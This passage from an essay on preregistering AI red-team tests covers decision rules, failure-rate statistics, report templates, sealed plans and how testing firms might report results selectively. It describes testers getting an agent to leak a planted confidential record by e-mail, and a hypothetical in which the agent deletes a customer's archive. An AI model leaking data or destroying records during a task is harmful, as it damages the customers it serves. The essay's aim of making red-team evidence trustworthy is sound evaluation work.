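| Decision | The developer may advertise the result as a pass only if the testers break two sites or fewer | Public |
| Publication | All counts by 31 July, whatever the result | Public |

The lottery has to come after registration because a firm that generated its own random numbers could keep generating new ones until it liked the list. Fixing the total at 12 prevents the firm from stopping as soon as it has three clean engagements in a row.

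The decision rule comes from the two hypotheses used earlier, an unsafe agent that the testers would break at half the sites and an acceptable one that they would break at a tenth. An acceptable agent has an 89% chance of two or fewer failures in 12 engagements, and an unsafe one has a 2% chance. A rule that allowed no failures would be much worse for the developer, because an acceptable agent would pass only 28% of the time.

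Without a registered rule, a developer that saw three failures would be tempted to decide that three was acceptable. But three failures are much weaker evidence of safety than two. Two failures in 12 give a likelihood ratio of 0.07, which cuts the odds that the agent is unsafe to about a fourteenth of what they were. Three failures give the 0.63 calculated earlier, which cuts the odds by only a little more than a third.

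Readers of the plan can criticize its choice between these two hypotheses. A bank might consider an agent unsafe if testers could break it at 20% of sites, but the bank would learn little from 12 engagements about whether they could. If the plan is public before testing starts, the bank can point this out while the firm still has time to add sites.

### The matching report

Ji and Shea-Blymyer asked 17 red-teaming practitioners what a report needs. *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, presented at the DEF CON 34 hacker convention, identifies four elements: the threat model (who is attacking and what they want), details of the method, the harms the testers produced, and information that helps someone fix the problem.

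These elements would be useful to an engineer, but the security firm could supply all four for each of its three hand-picked engagements. A customer also needs the counts. Kaur's template asks for those, along with the figures that show how much they are worth. In the report below, which combines the two lists, the firm approached 17 customers, five refused, and the testers broke two of the remaining 12:

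| Item | Entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | An outsider tries to obtain a confidential record by e-mail | Public |
| Customers approached, refused and tested | 17, 5 and 12 | Public |
| Unit and number of trials | One engagement; 12 trials | Public |
| Failures | 2 | Public |
| Exact 95% interval for the failure rate | 2% to 48% | Public |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.07, if testers break 50% of sites with an unsafe agent and 10% with an acceptable one | Public |
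| Planted flaws found | 2 of 2 | Public |
| Hours used | 431 of 480 at customer sites | Public |
| Departures from the plan | One tester fell ill, and another took over two sites | Public |
| Harms produced | The planted record left the company at two sites | Type public, transcripts for the developer and regulator |
| Information for repairs | The permissions and filter settings involved | Developer at once, public after the repair |
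| Claim supported | The agent met the registered standard, and testers broke 2 of 12 sites | Public |

Customers could also see the weaknesses of this evidence. Five of the 17 customers approached refused testing, so the failure rate among all 17 could be anywhere from 12%, if the testers would have broken none of those five sites, to 41%, if they would have broken all of them. The positive control is also weak evidence of the testers' skill. They found both planted flaws, but with only two flaws to find, the exact 95% confidence interval for their success rate starts at 16%, so the 50% figure in the likelihood ratio is still mostly an assumption.

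The firm could keep transcripts, customers' names and details of the attack sealed and still allow all of these calculations, as long as it disclosed the numbers of customers approached, trials and failures. Those counts must include any engagement that ended early, listed as incomplete.

### When a public plan warns the defenders

If a customer's security staff know the dates and methods of a test, they can tighten their settings during the test, much as factories in Gujarat could run their filters harder on audit days. Sealing the site names and attack plans largely prevents this. The budget, success rule and stopping rule can be public because knowing them would be little help to a defender.

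The firm can seal a plan by publishing its hash, a short code computed from the text. Anthropic used hashes to commit itself to unreleased reports on software flaws. If a document is short, outsiders may be able to guess its contents and check the guess against the hash. For example, if the firm published the hash of a single customer's name, an outsider with the customer list could compute the hashes of all 400 names and see which matched. The firm can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to the document before computing the hash.

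A firm can also hide a sealed plan by never opening it. Suppose the firm divides its 12 engagements into four sealed studies of three sites each, intending to open only the plan for a study with no failures. If half of all engagements fail, the chance that at least one study has no failures is 41%. The firm could then produce a genuine, dated plan for that study and never mention the other three. To prevent this, the registry has to publish how many sealed plans each company has filed and open all of them by a fixed date.

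A time stamp also doesn't prove that the plan was registered before the test. A developer could run an automated attack a hundred times in private, then register the settings that gave the best result. Vaccaro's template calls for researchers to disclose pilot tests and confirm that they have not begun collecting data, but notes that dishonest researchers can lie. An outside tester can offer better evidence if it receives the system only after registering the plan. When people carry out the attacks, contracts and invoices would show when the work began.

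### Leaving testers free to improvise

Red-teamers find serious problems by following up on what they notice, so scripting their attacks in advance would make them worse at it. Under the registration above, testers can instead try anything within the agreed scope for 40 hours, and the whole engagement counts as one trial. Their sealed initial ideas record where they started but do not bind them.

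If a test has several stages, the firm can register the rules for moving between them. Vaccaro's example is to make tasks easier if pilot accuracy is below 20% and harder if it is above 90%. A red team could similarly commit to giving every site another 20 hours if it misses both planted flaws. Testers who want to decide after each trial whether to stop can use the betting scores described earlier, which keep the false-alarm rate under control.

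Improvising testers will also find harms that nobody registered. Suppose the agent never sends out the planted record but deletes a customer's archive. Under the registered rule, that engagement does not count as a failure. If the firm could add the deletion to the failure count afterwards, it could also redefine failure to drop awkward results, which is the kind of selective reporting that registration is meant to prevent. But a developer should not be able to advertise a pass without mentioning such a harm. The registration could make this a condition, and require the firm to publish any serious unregistered harm separately, next to the main result.

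Purely exploratory red teaming, which looks for flaws to fix, does not need registration, because anyone can check a reproducible failure whatever the testers had planned. Registration matters when someone wants to use the results as evidence of a failure rate or of safety.

### Clients who forbid disclosure

Most of the report above contains no client information, and a security firm concerned that its clients would never agree to publication can ask for their consent to the rest before testing begins. Carro and colleagues suggest that *PREP-Eval* could set the requirements in an evaluation contract. The security firm's contracts could likewise require publication of the counts.

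Such a condition would lead more customers to refuse, which could worsen the bias that refusals already cause. But this bias is easier to handle than selection after the test, because customers who refuse in advance do not know the result, and the report can give the number of refusals.

Commercial pressure is a bigger difficulty. If only one testing firm insisted on the condition, it would lose business, because developers that dislike the condition could hire a competitor. Buyers could change that by refusing security claims that lack a registration number. Antivirus laboratories already have a partial version of this arrangement, since AMTSO's protocol requires them to announce tests in advance.

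### Enforcement

The record of clinical trial reporting justifies scepticism about enforcement. US law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day for missing trial results, yet results are still missing for nearly 30% of the trials required to report them. In March, the FDA sent messages asking for voluntary compliance. A voluntary registry for AI tests would have no fines, and companies could decline to use it.

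In the early 2000s, as Kaplan and Irvin recount, many major medical journals began to require advance registration as a condition of publication. This pressure worked without a regulator because researchers needed the journals. AI developers don't need them, so large customers, insurers and governments are the most likely sources of similar pressure.

Goldacre (2015) argued in *How to Get All Trials Reported* for better data, individual accountability and audits of who had reported their trials. A registry of red-team tests could do much of this automatically by listing each company's overdue reports and naming the person responsible for each test. It could not list unregistered tests, so readers would have to treat a clean result from one as if the company had picked it from an unknown number of others.

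Even a poorly enforced registry would give customers more information than they have now. If AI companies failed to report results as often as sponsors of US clinical trials do, about 30% of registered results would be missing, and worst-case bounds on the failure rate would be 30 percentage points apart. A customer who has only three write-ups from an unknown number of engagements cannot calculate any useful bounds.
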